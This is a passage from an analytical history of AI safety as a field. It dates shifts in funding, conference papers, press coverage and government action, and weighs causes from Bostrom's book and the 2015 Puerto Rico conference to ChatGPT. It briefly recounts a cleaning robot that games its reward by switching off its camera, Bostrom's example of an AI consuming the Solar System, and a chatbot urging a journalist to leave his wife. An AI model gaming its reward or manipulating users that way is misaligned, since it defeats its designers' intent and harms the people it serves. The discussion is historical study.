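ln(share) = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·max(0, *t* − *τ*)

where *t* is the year and *τ* is the year of the break. The series grows by e^*b* − 1 a year before the break and by e^(*b*+*c*) − 1 after it. By default the software requires at least three points in the first and last segments, including the break itself. It allows one break in a series of seven to eleven points and none in a shorter one. The conference series has eight points, so it can have one break, between 2021 and 2024.

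The best place for the shift is 2022, with growth of 38% a year before it and 76% a year after. For the fourth step, Rammon, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Results Between Survey Analysis Software and the National Cancer Institute Joinpoint*, recommend the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for series with fewer than ten points. A model's BIC score falls as its fit improves and rises with each extra number it estimates, so the model with the lowest score is preferred. Scores in the table are comparable only within a column.

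| Model | Squared error | BIC, all years | BIC without 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 0.41 | −2.46 | −2.30 |
| Two joined lines, breaking in 2022 | 0.25 | −2.42 | −2.55 |
| One growth rate, with a jump in 2024 | 0.12 | −3.14 | −3.29 |

The single line scores slightly better than the two joined lines when all eight years are included, but the joined lines score better without 2019. The case for a break in 2022 therefore fails the fifth step, because it depends on excluding 2019, a year with nine safety papers.

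The third model, a "jump model", does much better. Chen and colleagues mention it for series whose level changes suddenly, for example because doctors adopt a new system for coding diseases. Applied to the conference papers, it gives steady growth of about 40% a year plus a one-off doubling between 2023 and 2024. Removing any single year leaves a jump of 1.9 to 2.4 times. Even without the 2024 figure, the jump appears between 2023 and 2025.

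The share seems to have made one large jump in level and then returned to roughly its earlier growth rate. The jump model deserves less trust than its BIC alone would justify, because 2024 already stood out in the ratios before anyone fitted the model, and the BIC doesn't penalise that. A change in coding cannot explain the jump, because the model that read the abstracts used one definition throughout. But some researchers may have moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots, in which case similar work would now count as advanced AI safety.

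Different methods often find different breaks, even with much better data. Rammon and colleagues analysed the share of American children with private health insurance from 2007 to 2018. The Joinpoint software found breaks in 2010 and 2013, but a second program supported only the 2010 break.

The last point in a series needs care because its data may be incomplete. When a reader of a chart from the 2025 headcount of AI safety organisations asked whether growth was levelling off, the compiler replied that it was only September, so organisations founded later that year were missing. The 2026 conference figures also lack NeurIPS. This has little effect on the share, since the share is similar at all three conferences, but it would make growth in a raw count appear to slow.

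### Removing the lag

Authors choose the topic of a conference paper many months before it appears. For the 2024 meetings, ICLR took submissions until 28 September 2023, ICML until 1 February 2024 and NeurIPS until 22 May 2024. If a typical project takes six months, authors chose their topics for these meetings between late March and late November 2023. A jump in the number of papers at the 2024 meetings therefore points to decisions made in 2023.

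The assumed project length is a guess. If projects took a year, the window for choosing them would move back to September 2022 through May 2023, and some of the choices would predate ChatGPT. The 2023 papers reflect even earlier decisions. ICLR closed submissions for its 2023 meeting on 28 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. If ICML and NeurIPS kept roughly the same calendar as in 2024, researchers had at most six months to react to ChatGPT before the 2023 deadlines. The modest ratio for 2023 is therefore not evidence that researchers ignored it.

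Preprints offer a rough check, because authors can post them as soon as they finish. *A genealogy of AI safety* dates the papers in its arXiv search by submission, and their number grew by 22% in 2022, 108% in 2023 and 146% in 2024. The acceleration began in 2023, as expected from the lag. This is only mild support, since these are counts rather than shares. The number of safety papers at the three conferences also doubled in 2023, partly because the conferences accepted a third more papers overall.

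The other indicators have different lags. An open letter takes weeks to organise, an international declaration takes months to negotiate, and a funder may investigate a grant for months before awarding it. Shifts in survey results are the hardest to date, since a rise between the 2016 and 2022 waves could have happened in any year in between.

### The five indicators together

| Indicator | First clear movement | Largest movement | Date of the largest movement without the lag |
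|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 2015 | 2025–2026 | 2025–2026 |
| Publications | 2015 in the broad sense; by 2022 in the narrow sense | 2024 | 2023 |
| Press coverage | 2009 for AI in general; about 2017 for "existential risk" | 2023 | 2023 |
| Expert surveys | Between 2016 and 2022 | Between 2016 and 2022 | Between 2016 and 2022 |
| Public statements | 2015 | 2023 | 2023 |

Some of these dates depend on when people started counting. The narrow series of conference papers begins in 2019, so it cannot show an earlier rise. The press row leaves out the September 2026 surge, which nobody has yet measured in newspapers. The 2015 public statement is the open letter from the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico.

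The survey row fits the others least well because support for more safety research had risen to 68% by the summer of 2022, before the largest changes in press coverage, papers and official statements. Researchers may have changed their minds privately before they changed their work or signed letters.

### What the record before 2014 allows

*A genealogy of AI safety* lists only nine events from 2005 to 2013. The five up to 2012 are all foundings of organisations. It lists no grants or papers from those years, although Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $125,000 in 2007 and Steve Omohundro published an influential paper in 2008. The chronology has fewer early events partly because its compiler searched recent years in much more detail.

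A series built from such a list will show growth even if activity stays the same. The only long series that applies the same rule to every year, the *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016, has fewer than eight mentions of loss of control a year, which is enough to compare decades but too few to date a shift.

The Singularity Institute spent about $640,000 in 2010, and the entire field spent about $6.6 million in 2016. If the field did not grow between those years, the records must omit nine-tenths of the spending in 2010. That is hard to believe, because a participant remembered about twenty people in the Californian group. The records therefore show that the field was tiny before 2014, and probably that it grew slowly, but they cannot date a change point within that period.

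### Three shifts or fewer

The main evidence for a first shift between 2014 and 2016 is spending, which rose 1.9-fold in 2015 and doubled in 2016. Over the same two years, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the work spread from essentially two organisations to more than 50 with some explicit programme. By comparison, MIRI's revenue grew by about 23% a year between 2010 and 2013. Growth clearly sped up, but three yearly totals are too few to say exactly when.

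Open Philanthropy's totals cover more years, but they depend on a few large grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts the funder's giving at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Excluding the grant of about $5.6 million to Berkeley lowers the 2016 figure to about $1 million, less than in 2015, and excluding the $30 million for OpenAI lowers the 2017 figure to $13.2 million. With both grants left out, the first large rise comes in 2017 instead of 2016.

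The evidence about scientists in this period is thinner. Many signed the 2015 letter, and 70% of those surveyed in 2016 considered the problem of AI pursuing the wrong goal at least moderately important. But nobody had asked a comparable group that question before, so the survey doesn't show when researchers came to think this. Three years later, still only 0.3% of papers at the main conferences were about safety. The evidence therefore supports no claim broader than "some scientists."

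The second shift is better documented. In 2023 the monthly number of articles on generative AI rose to about twelve times its 2022 level, Britain set up its taskforce, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. Researchers also chose the topics of the papers behind the 2024 jump around 2023. Journalists, ministers and conference authors don't share a budget or a calendar, so an error in one series is unlikely to have produced the same date in the others. The label 2023 would fit most of this evidence, but 2022–2024 also covers the acceleration in governance grants and the appearance of the papers.

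Two series do not fit the pattern. ETO reports an especially big jump in the number of safety articles in 2023, but its estimate of safety's share of AI research stayed at about 2%, probably mostly because of its broad definition and earlier end date. The other is from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, whose yearly funding for the field fell from a peak of $81.7 million in 2021 to about $46 million in 2023, just as the subject became respectable elsewhere.

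The third shift, in 2025 and 2026, appears only in funding. The conference share grew no faster than before, and press coverage of generative AI had dropped by nearly half between June 2023 and March 2025. Funders roughly doubled their commitments in 2025 and expect a larger increase in 2026. In *AI safety funder bulletin*, the listed funders' giving rises from $554 million to an expected total of about $1.8 billion in 2026. Giving still grows at least 2.8 times if any one funder is removed from both years, so the rise doesn't depend on a single donor.

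Part of the increase comes from a funder new to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and put the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of AI resilience only in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Coefficient Giving is also on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, up from more than $1 billion in 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Given the sums in *AI safety funder bulletin*, AI safety's share of that giving grew from about 40% to about half, so the funder's priorities changed somewhat as well as its budget.

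The rise in funding in 2025–2026 may not be a separate shift. If spending had grown at a constant rate from $1.75 million in 2014 to the $1.8 billion expected in 2026, it would have doubled about every 14 months and reached roughly $570 million in 2024. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the 2024 total at $111.2 million, and replacing its $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy with the funder's own broader figure of $168 million raises the total only to about $216 million. Some of the recent rise may therefore be funders catching up after several slow years, which fits Open Philanthropy's admission that it spent too slowly in 2024. Comparable totals exist only for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and a formal test needs seven, so "a rise in the scale of funding" is a safer description than "a change point".

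These dates give five periods:

- **2000–2013:** a tiny field with thin records
- **2014–2016:** the first large donors and support from some scientists
- **2017–2021:** growth without a clearly dated break
- **2022–2024:** the shift in the press, governments and mainstream research
- **2025–2026:** the rise in the scale of funding

### How the definition of legitimacy changes the date

| Test of legitimacy | Date |
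|---|---|
| A large foundation makes the subject a priority | 2016 |
| A clear majority of surveyed researchers want more safety research | By 2022 |
| Safety exceeds 1% of papers at the main conferences | 2023 |
| Safety's share of those papers jumps | 2024, or 2023 by date of decision |
| Governments open offices for the subject and sign a joint declaration | 2023 |
| Laws impose duties on the makers of the most advanced models | 2025 |
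| Funders expect to commit more than $1 billion in a year | 2026 |

Funding gives both the earliest date, 2016, and the latest, 2026. The date is 2016 if a subject becomes legitimate when a serious funder first backs it, and 2026 if it needs funding on the scale of an established field. Papers give a narrower range, but only under the narrow definition of safety. Under ETO's broad definition, the share of papers on safety did not visibly change up to 2023.

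Dates based on round thresholds can also look more precise than they are. Safety made up 0.96% of conference papers in 2022, and with two more papers it would have reached 1% a year earlier than it did. In the 2016 survey, 49% of respondents wanted more safety research, with a margin of error of 8 points, so the true share of researchers may already have been above half.

The date of the shift in official action depends on how much a government must do for its action to count. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the Obama administration was trying to understand the subject in 2016. Governments set up offices and issued declarations in 2023. The European Union's AI Act, a broad law, came into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. Governments can also reverse themselves much faster than a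 research field can. In January 2025, while safety's share of conference papers was still rising, the new American administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI.

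## What caused the shift of 2014 to 2016

A few advocates and donors, many of whom knew one another, did most to make catastrophic AI risk a respectable subject between 2014 and 2016. Progress in AI helped by making their warnings more plausible, but there is little sign that it would have made the subject respectable by itself in those years. The evidence is mainly dated documents, a guest list and the testimony of people who changed their minds. Most of it comes from participants, some of whom had reasons to overrate their own role.

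### Four tests

An alleged cause of the shift should pass four tests:

1. It came before the effect, with enough time to act.
2. A route leads from it to the effect through particular people, meetings or payments.
3. The effect is missing where the cause is missing.
4. People who changed their minds name it as a reason, preferably at the time.

The hardest thing to check is whether the shift would have happened without a proposed cause, because we can't rerun those years. The best substitute is to look at earlier years and at groups that the proposed cause did not persuade.

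| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, makes a breakthrough in image recognition |
| January 2014 | Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, begins to look into AI risk |
| April 2014 | Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark publish a warning |
| July 2014 | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears |
| January 2015 | The Puerto Rico conference, its open letter and Elon Musk's $10 million gift |
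| July 2015 | The Future of Life Institute announces 37 research grants |
| September 2015 | Open Philanthropy moves AI risk to the top of its list |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears |

*Concrete Problems* and AlphaGo's victory over Lee both came too late to explain Musk's gift or the grants of 2015. *Superintelligence* came too late to explain why Open Philanthropy started its investigation, though it may explain why the investigation ended as it did.

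### *Superintelligence* and its reception

Bostrom argued that AI could quickly go from human level to far beyond it, and might become an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. In one of his examples, an AI that has to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, turns the Solar System, including the people in it, into computing hardware.

The most useful witness to the book's effect is Holden Karnofsky, who declined to recommend the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) to donors in 2010 and published his full reasons for doubting it in 2012. Karnofsky (2016) announced his change of mind that September in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and gave the details in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He recalled that, until 2012, the most important fact about MIRI was that hardly anyone with relevant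 expertise endorsed it. He had assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them.

He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it.

Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it was published, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the criticisms he read compelling. He described all this as his "most dramatic update", so he was persuaded by the reaction to arguments he had known for years.

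Peter (2016) gave a similar explanation in *The AI Safety Landscape*, a December post on an investment blog. He thought Bostrom's book had made many more people willing to express concern because it looked academic and neutral enough to cite, whereas MIRI's versions of the same arguments lacked prestige. He also gave MIRI some credit for moving closer to mainstream ideas about how AI would develop. Peter had donated to MIRI, so he had no obvious motive for giving Bostrom most of the credit.

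The book also does fairly well on the third test, because MIRI had made similar arguments for a decade with little effect. But 2014 differed from 2004 in other ways, including the success of deep learning. Burden writes only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding, and treats deep learning as a joint cause.

Karnofsky had also begun to change his mind before *Superintelligence* came out, and the book's reception probably completed the change. In a June 2014 post, which he quotes in his later account, he guessed that the lack of work on AI risk was not due to justified confidence that the work was unnecessary.

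### The warnings of Hawking, Musk and Russell

Hawking, Russell and Tegmark warned in April 2014 that the long-term effects of AI would depend on whether anyone could control it. In October, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Both warnings reached a large audience, but Bill Joy's essay had done the same in 2000 without drawing in researchers or donors. Karnofsky mentions the support of public figures only briefly when explaining his change of mind and does not name Hawking.

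Russell's opinion counted for more because he was an AI specialist, though not with everyone. A machine-learning researcher who entered the field in those years later recalled colleagues dismissing Russell as a representative of outdated methods. The same researcher had implied in an earlier memoir that Russell first spoke out after *Superintelligence* appeared. The researcher had misremembered the order of events, and later checked and found that Russell had spoken out at a conference panel in 2013, before the book came out.

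Musk's warning mattered mainly because he later provided money. He and Hawking were both advisers to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) mentions, so the celebrities and the advocates were not independent of each other.

### Puerto Rico, the letter and the grants

The Future of Life Institute held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the Institute, CSER and Jaan Tallinn funded and organised the event. Tallinn had co-founded both bodies and was a major donor to MIRI. The organising committee included Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2009. No journalists attended, and participants could not repeat what others had said without permission.

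The caption of the group photograph names 79 people, including Musk, Bostrom, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI later that year. Much of the programme covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. But on the Sunday afternoon, Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky joined a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Six years earlier, Horvitz and Selman had reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

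The Institute published the open letter on 11 January. According to *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), the signatories argued that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. CSER counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first to sign, and the number of signatories later reached about 8,600.

People could sign such a mild text without believing that AI posed an extinction risk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google attended the conference and signed, but in 2023 he co-wrote the article that called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

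Four days after the letter, Musk gave the Institute $10 million. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as explaining, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, also says the researchers' agreement moved him to donate.

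The letter can't be the whole explanation for the gift, because Musk had already warned about AI and advised CSER. The contemporary *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants* gives *Superintelligence* as part of his motive. Four days is also a short time to arrange a gift of that size, so he had probably discussed it at the conference or earlier. The letter may have determined the timing, and it certainly gave him a respectable public reason for the gift.

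The Institute received nearly 300 applications and chose 37 projects, which were to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. At least six of the grants went to people in the photograph: Russell, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans, Heather Roff, and the presidents of two major AI societies, Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi. Another grant, worth £1 million, went to Bostrom's institute and CSER, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The money therefore brought in established academics and strengthened the advocates' organisations.

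Seb Farquhar's estimates, which AI Impacts republished, imply that recipients spent about $2.6 million of the grant money in 2016. Spending across the field rose by $3.28 million that year, so the grants could account for at most about four-fifths of the rise. The true share is probably lower, because some projects were about autonomous weapons or the economy and may not have counted as AI safety. By the same estimates, the grants account for none of the rise in 2015.

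Musk's gift also discouraged some other donors. *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (Gaensbauer, 2016) quotes one donor who had become cautious about giving to the field because useful gaps were now harder to find. Yet MIRI's director had described ways to spend up to $6 million in a year, over three times its planned budget. Peter noticed that donations from MIRI's usual supporters had stagnated, though he thought this was because the old division between MIRI and mainstream researchers was fading.

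### How Open Philanthropy came to enter the field

Open Philanthropy's entry into the field is the best-documented link between the advocates and lasting funding. The funder's 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists conversations with three senior computer scientists, Tom Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich, between February and April 2014. Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference. It sent its programme officer Howie Lempel and an adviser, the doctoral student Jacob Steinhardt, to the conference, which the three computer scientists also attended.

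In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". It still ranked biosecurity first, partly because it did not know whether Musk's funding had left any worthwhile projects in need of money. To find out, it followed the Institute's grant competition closely. Lempel read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, another adviser, who worked on AI at the Chinese company Baidu. They concluded that the $6 million available would not cover all the promising proposals.

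Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000 to fund extra projects. It thought the competition would very probably not have funded them otherwise, though some might have found money elsewhere. The additional funding also let the competition support one- and two-year projects without leaving some of Musk's money unspent, since his money had to go out in equal parts over three years.

According to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), AI risk was among the funder's top priorities by September 2015, and the funder was considering a full-time hire. It hired Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had also been in Puerto Rico and had surveyed the field for it on contract. In 2016 it made the large grant for Russell's new centre at Berkeley. An article from that time, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, credited the Future of Life Institute with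 partly winning Karnofsky over.

The funder's own explanations changed. In March 2015 it emphasised the conference and the letter, and mentioned *Superintelligence* only as a source of arguments. Eighteen months later Karnofsky put the book's reception first and the conference second, and wrote that he had not read the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. A decade later, Berger and Oehlsen described the early work and mentioned the rate of AI progress, but neither the book nor the conference.

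These documents had different purposes, so the differences don't prove that anyone misremembered. Still, after ChatGPT it was natural to remember AI progress as the reason for concern, and a successful funder may remember its decisions as more far-sighted than they were. The documents from 2015 are the most reliable evidence of Open Philanthropy's reasons, though a public post can leave out private ones.

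The 2015 report also shows how the funder reasoned about the letter. If the signatories really supported research on loss of control, that was a reason to take the risk seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, that was also a reason to worry, because the people best placed to examine the risk were not doing so.

This argument could have led to a different conclusion. Researchers might have explained convincingly why the problem was not real, and some tried to do so in an online debate about the book. Open Philanthropy read their objections and found them weak. If it had found them sound, it would have had much less reason to act on the letter.

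### What deep learning contributed

Deep learning passes the timing test easily. The breakthrough in image recognition came two years before *Superintelligence*, and Google bought DeepMind in early 2014.

The explanation based on progress in machine learning does less well on the third test. Everyone in the field could see the progress in 2013 and 2014, yet two institutes did nearly all the work on catastrophic risk. The specialists who knew most about deep learning were among the least worried. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all played down the danger, although Bengio soon came to think a few people should study it.

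Open Philanthropy also noticed that deep learning was less represented among the 37 projects than it might have been. The terms of the grants may partly explain this. The Institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. But if progress itself had been persuading researchers, the people making it should have been among the first to take up the subject.

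A delayed effect is possible, since researchers take time to change direction. Karnofsky's testimony also shows that progress did matter to him. His main technical objection in 2012 was that future AI would probably work as a "tool" rather than an "agent". A tool, like a route planner, suggests what to do and leaves the action to a person, while an agent acts on the world to pursue its goal.

Karnofsky suspected this was the experts' unstated counterargument, but he found no AI researchers making it in response to Bostrom. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. This method seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it harder to inspect how a system reached its decisions, which weakened his hope that people could check a tool's reasoning.

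AI progress also affected how much Karnofsky wanted to do. In his May 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of AI transforming the world within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that if he had thought the chance negligible, AI risk would still have been important enough for Open Philanthropy to work on, but a lower priority. People can be wrong about what they would have done, but his statement suggests that progress influenced the size of the commitment more than the decision to enter the field.

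### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

By 2016 the advocates had money and some well-known supporters, but many researchers still avoided the subject. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) recalled watching speakers at that summer's White House meetings on AI insist on discussing only short-term issues, then describe their own research in terms of control and transparency.

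In June of that year Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, offered these researchers a way to work on safety without talking about superintelligence. They wrote about "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to do its job.
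- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot must learn what to throw away without asking its owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in an office and now has to work safely in a factory.

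The first two resemble Bostrom's fears, since in each the system does what its designers specified instead of what they wanted. But Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. They listed MIRI and Bostrom's institute under the heading "Futurist Community", separate from their own empirical work. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

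Amodei attributed the paper largely to progress in AI. In the conversation that Conn introduced, he told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that speech recognisers could do very well on American speakers and terribly on people with other accents. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. Systems trained by reinforcement learning were also beginning to control physical equipment, which made failures more serious. He had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but wanted to study systems that people were already building or would soon build.

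The people who had been promoting the subject nevertheless had a part in the paper, and half of its six authors had links to them. Amodei had joined Karnofsky and Steinhardt in 2013 for a meeting with MIRI about its strategy, and later helped Open Philanthropy judge applications for the Institute's grants. Steinhardt and Christiano, two of his co-authors, had been in Puerto Rico, and one of the Institute's grants supported Christiano's work. The acknowledgements include Karnofsky and Dewey, along with senior researchers at Google and OpenAI.

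The paper appeared too late to explain the first large donations, but it probably made the subject easier to take up afterwards. Within days of its release, Karnofsky updated his May post to link to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still described the original paper's list of problems as commonly cited, but used real cases to argue that such frameworks leave out important aspects of how systems fail. The original paper's immediate effect on research was small, judging by safety's tiny share of conference papers in 2019.

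### Advocates or progress

There are reasons to think that progress in AI would have made the subject respectable even without the advocates. In the advocates' own letter, the signatories cited rapid progress as the reason to act. Companies were also bound to notice when their products failed. And advocates had warned about AI since 2000 but attracted little money until deep learning began to work.

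The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion, because progress without a respected advocate had led to little by mid-2014. Once both were in place, spending on the field nearly quadrupled in two years. This suggests that the field needed both, but the evidence is weak because each combination occurred only once.

The order of events suggests that progress in AI was not the main cause, since progress should have persuaded deep learning specialists before donors. The first large gifts came from Musk, who had attended the conference in Puerto Rico, and Open Philanthropy, which had sent two people there. They gave within months of the conference, while most deep learning specialists remained sceptical for years.

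Whatever Bostrom or Musk had done, the failures that Amodei described would probably have led companies to study reliability, which is AI safety in the broad sense. It is much less clear that faulty speech recognisers would have led anyone to pay for research on losing control of machines smarter than people.

The advocates therefore probably made the subject respectable several years earlier than it would otherwise have been, though the number of years is a guess. They also tied it to catastrophe. Progress in AI made people more willing to listen and led the largest new donor to commit more.

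This conclusion would be weaker if established AI researchers had taken up loss of control before 2014 without contact with the advocates. The closest case is Russell, who spoke about it in 2013, but he also served on CSER's advisory board. It is unclear whether the advocates influenced him or recruited someone who already agreed with them.

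## What caused the shift of 2022 to 2024 and the growth since

ChatGPT probably set off the shift of 2022 to 2024 by getting people interested in AI, but organisations founded years earlier and warnings from eminent scientists better explain why so much official attention went to catastrophe. Funding rose later because donors had more money to give and better AI systems made safety research more useful. The best-known incidents of 2026 came too late to explain most of the increase.

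### November 2022 to November 2023

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, is the source for most of the British events in this table. Murray (2023) describes the chatbots' first months.

| Month | Events |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on the 30th |
| January 2023 | ChatGPT has more than 100 million users |
| February | A Microsoft chatbot tells a journalist to leave his wife |
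| March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 on the 14th; the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter on the 22nd; Britain publishes a policy paper on AI regulation |
| April | Britain announces its £100 million taskforce |
| May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to speak freely about the risks; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic meet the prime minister, Rishi Sunak; the extinction statement appears on the 30th |
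| June | Sunak announces a summit and turns the taskforce towards safety |
| July | Four leading companies form the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research |
| September | Ursula von der Leyen repeats the extinction warning to the European Parliament |
| October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| November | The Bletchley summit takes place, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

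People usually name seven of these as causes or turning points: ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure, the extinction statement, the taskforce and the summit. A yearly series contains only one change between 2022 and 2023, so it gives one equation with seven unknowns:

change from 2022 to 2023 = effect of ChatGPT + effect of GPT-4 + … + effect of the summit

Any division of the credit that adds up to the right total fits equally well.

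Monthly data help separate possible causes, but they can't separate the effects of GPT-4 and the pause letter, which came eight days apart. The two are also connected, because the letter called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. If the letter led to a thousand news articles, GPT-4 was partly responsible for them, and even daily data couldn't show how much.

The order of events rules out some explanations. The extinction statement can't have caused the taskforce, which Britain had announced a month earlier. The idea of a summit didn't come from the statement either. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed a London summit on the ethics of AI, and the three company heads suggested to Sunak that Britain could lead one on AI governance.

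### News, searches and speeches by month

In the ten newspapers studied in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, the number of AI headlines rose every month, from 44 in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023. The rise began well before GPT-4 and the letters, so ChatGPT is the most likely initial cause. The index of anxious headlines, however, started to fall in March, just as the public warnings became more prominent. This is weak evidence that the warnings did not make headlines more anxious, but the index mostly measures style, and the data end one day after the extinction statement.

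Google searches followed a similar pattern in the first three months. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found that searches about AI had roughly tripled in less than a year. Searches about AI alignment had quadrupled in two years, but Stewart saw no clear effect of ChatGPT's release on them, and they were still about as rare as searches about colonising the Moon. Since "alignment" is jargon, newcomers worried about AI may have searched for other terms.

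Search data can also jump for no obvious reason. According to *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. A reader suggested that a European consultation on AI rules caused the rise, but its dates don't match well. The sudden start and end look more like automated searches or a fault in the data than a change in people's concerns.

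*Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, from the University of Helsinki, describes two collections of speeches in the British Parliament. The first has 1,025 speeches that mention AI, from 2015 to July 2022, with a peak of more than 250 in 2018. The second has 501 speeches from December 2022 to April 2024 and includes a new topic, the risks of AI. But the second collection includes only debates with AI in the title, where speakers have more time to discuss risk than someone who mentions AI in passing. Part of the change may therefore come from how the speeches were selected.

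The parliamentary calendar also affects the counts. The Commons held its first general debate on AI on 29 June 2023, as Matt Warman noted when opening it (House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). A monthly count would rise that June because of the scheduled debate.

Speakers often say what prompted them, so coding the reasons they give would separate the events better than counting mentions does. In a written question on 9 May 2023, the government was asked what it made of Hinton's concerns (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)). The MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter in a debate on data protection. In a Lords debate that July, a speaker mentioned progress in language models and then said that questions of existential risk had "resurfaced" (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

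### Interest in AI and interest in its risks

Safety's share of conference papers already accounts for the general growth of AI research. Other indicators can be corrected with a comparison series, which should respond to general interest in AI but not to worry about its risks. If the growth of the risk series divided by the growth of the comparison series is near 1, the risk received more attention only because AI did.

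For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 free news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. For companies, *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) gives the share of annual reports that mention AI risks and the share that mention using AI.

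| Risk series | Growth | Comparison series | Growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles with language about danger, before and after ChatGPT | 7.6-fold | All news articles about AI | 6.4-fold | 1.2 |
| Safety papers at the three main conferences, 2023 to 2024 | 3.7-fold | All accepted papers | 1.35-fold | 2.7 |
| Annual reports that mention AI risks, 2022 to 2025 | 8.6-fold | Annual reports that mention using AI | 2.0-fold | 4.3 |

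Nearly all the growth in the press came from the larger number of articles about AI. Google may favour recent articles in its results, which would exaggerate the growth in volume but probably not the change in share. The articles also came to present AI as the source of danger more often. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 400 sentences with language about danger, and the proportion in which AI was the source rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of this concerned fraud and other specific abuses, though vague threats from AI also doubled.

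Among researchers, most of the growth was specific to safety. The change among companies was even larger relative to the use of AI, but company reports can mention any risk from AI, so they are weak evidence of fear of extinction. They also lag behind events, since most of those published in 2023 covered financial years that ended in 2022, and the largest jump, from 9.8% to 30.4%, came in 2024.

Papers on AI fairness would be a better comparison for safety papers than AI papers as a whole. Fairness researchers also study harm, and ChatGPT gave them a new kind of system to examine. If fairness papers increased as fast as safety papers, the cause was probably concern about AI's harms in general. If they increased much more slowly, something drew researchers to the risks of advanced AI in particular. The language model that sorted the three conferences' papers put ethics and fairness in a separate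 class, so its yearly results could test this.

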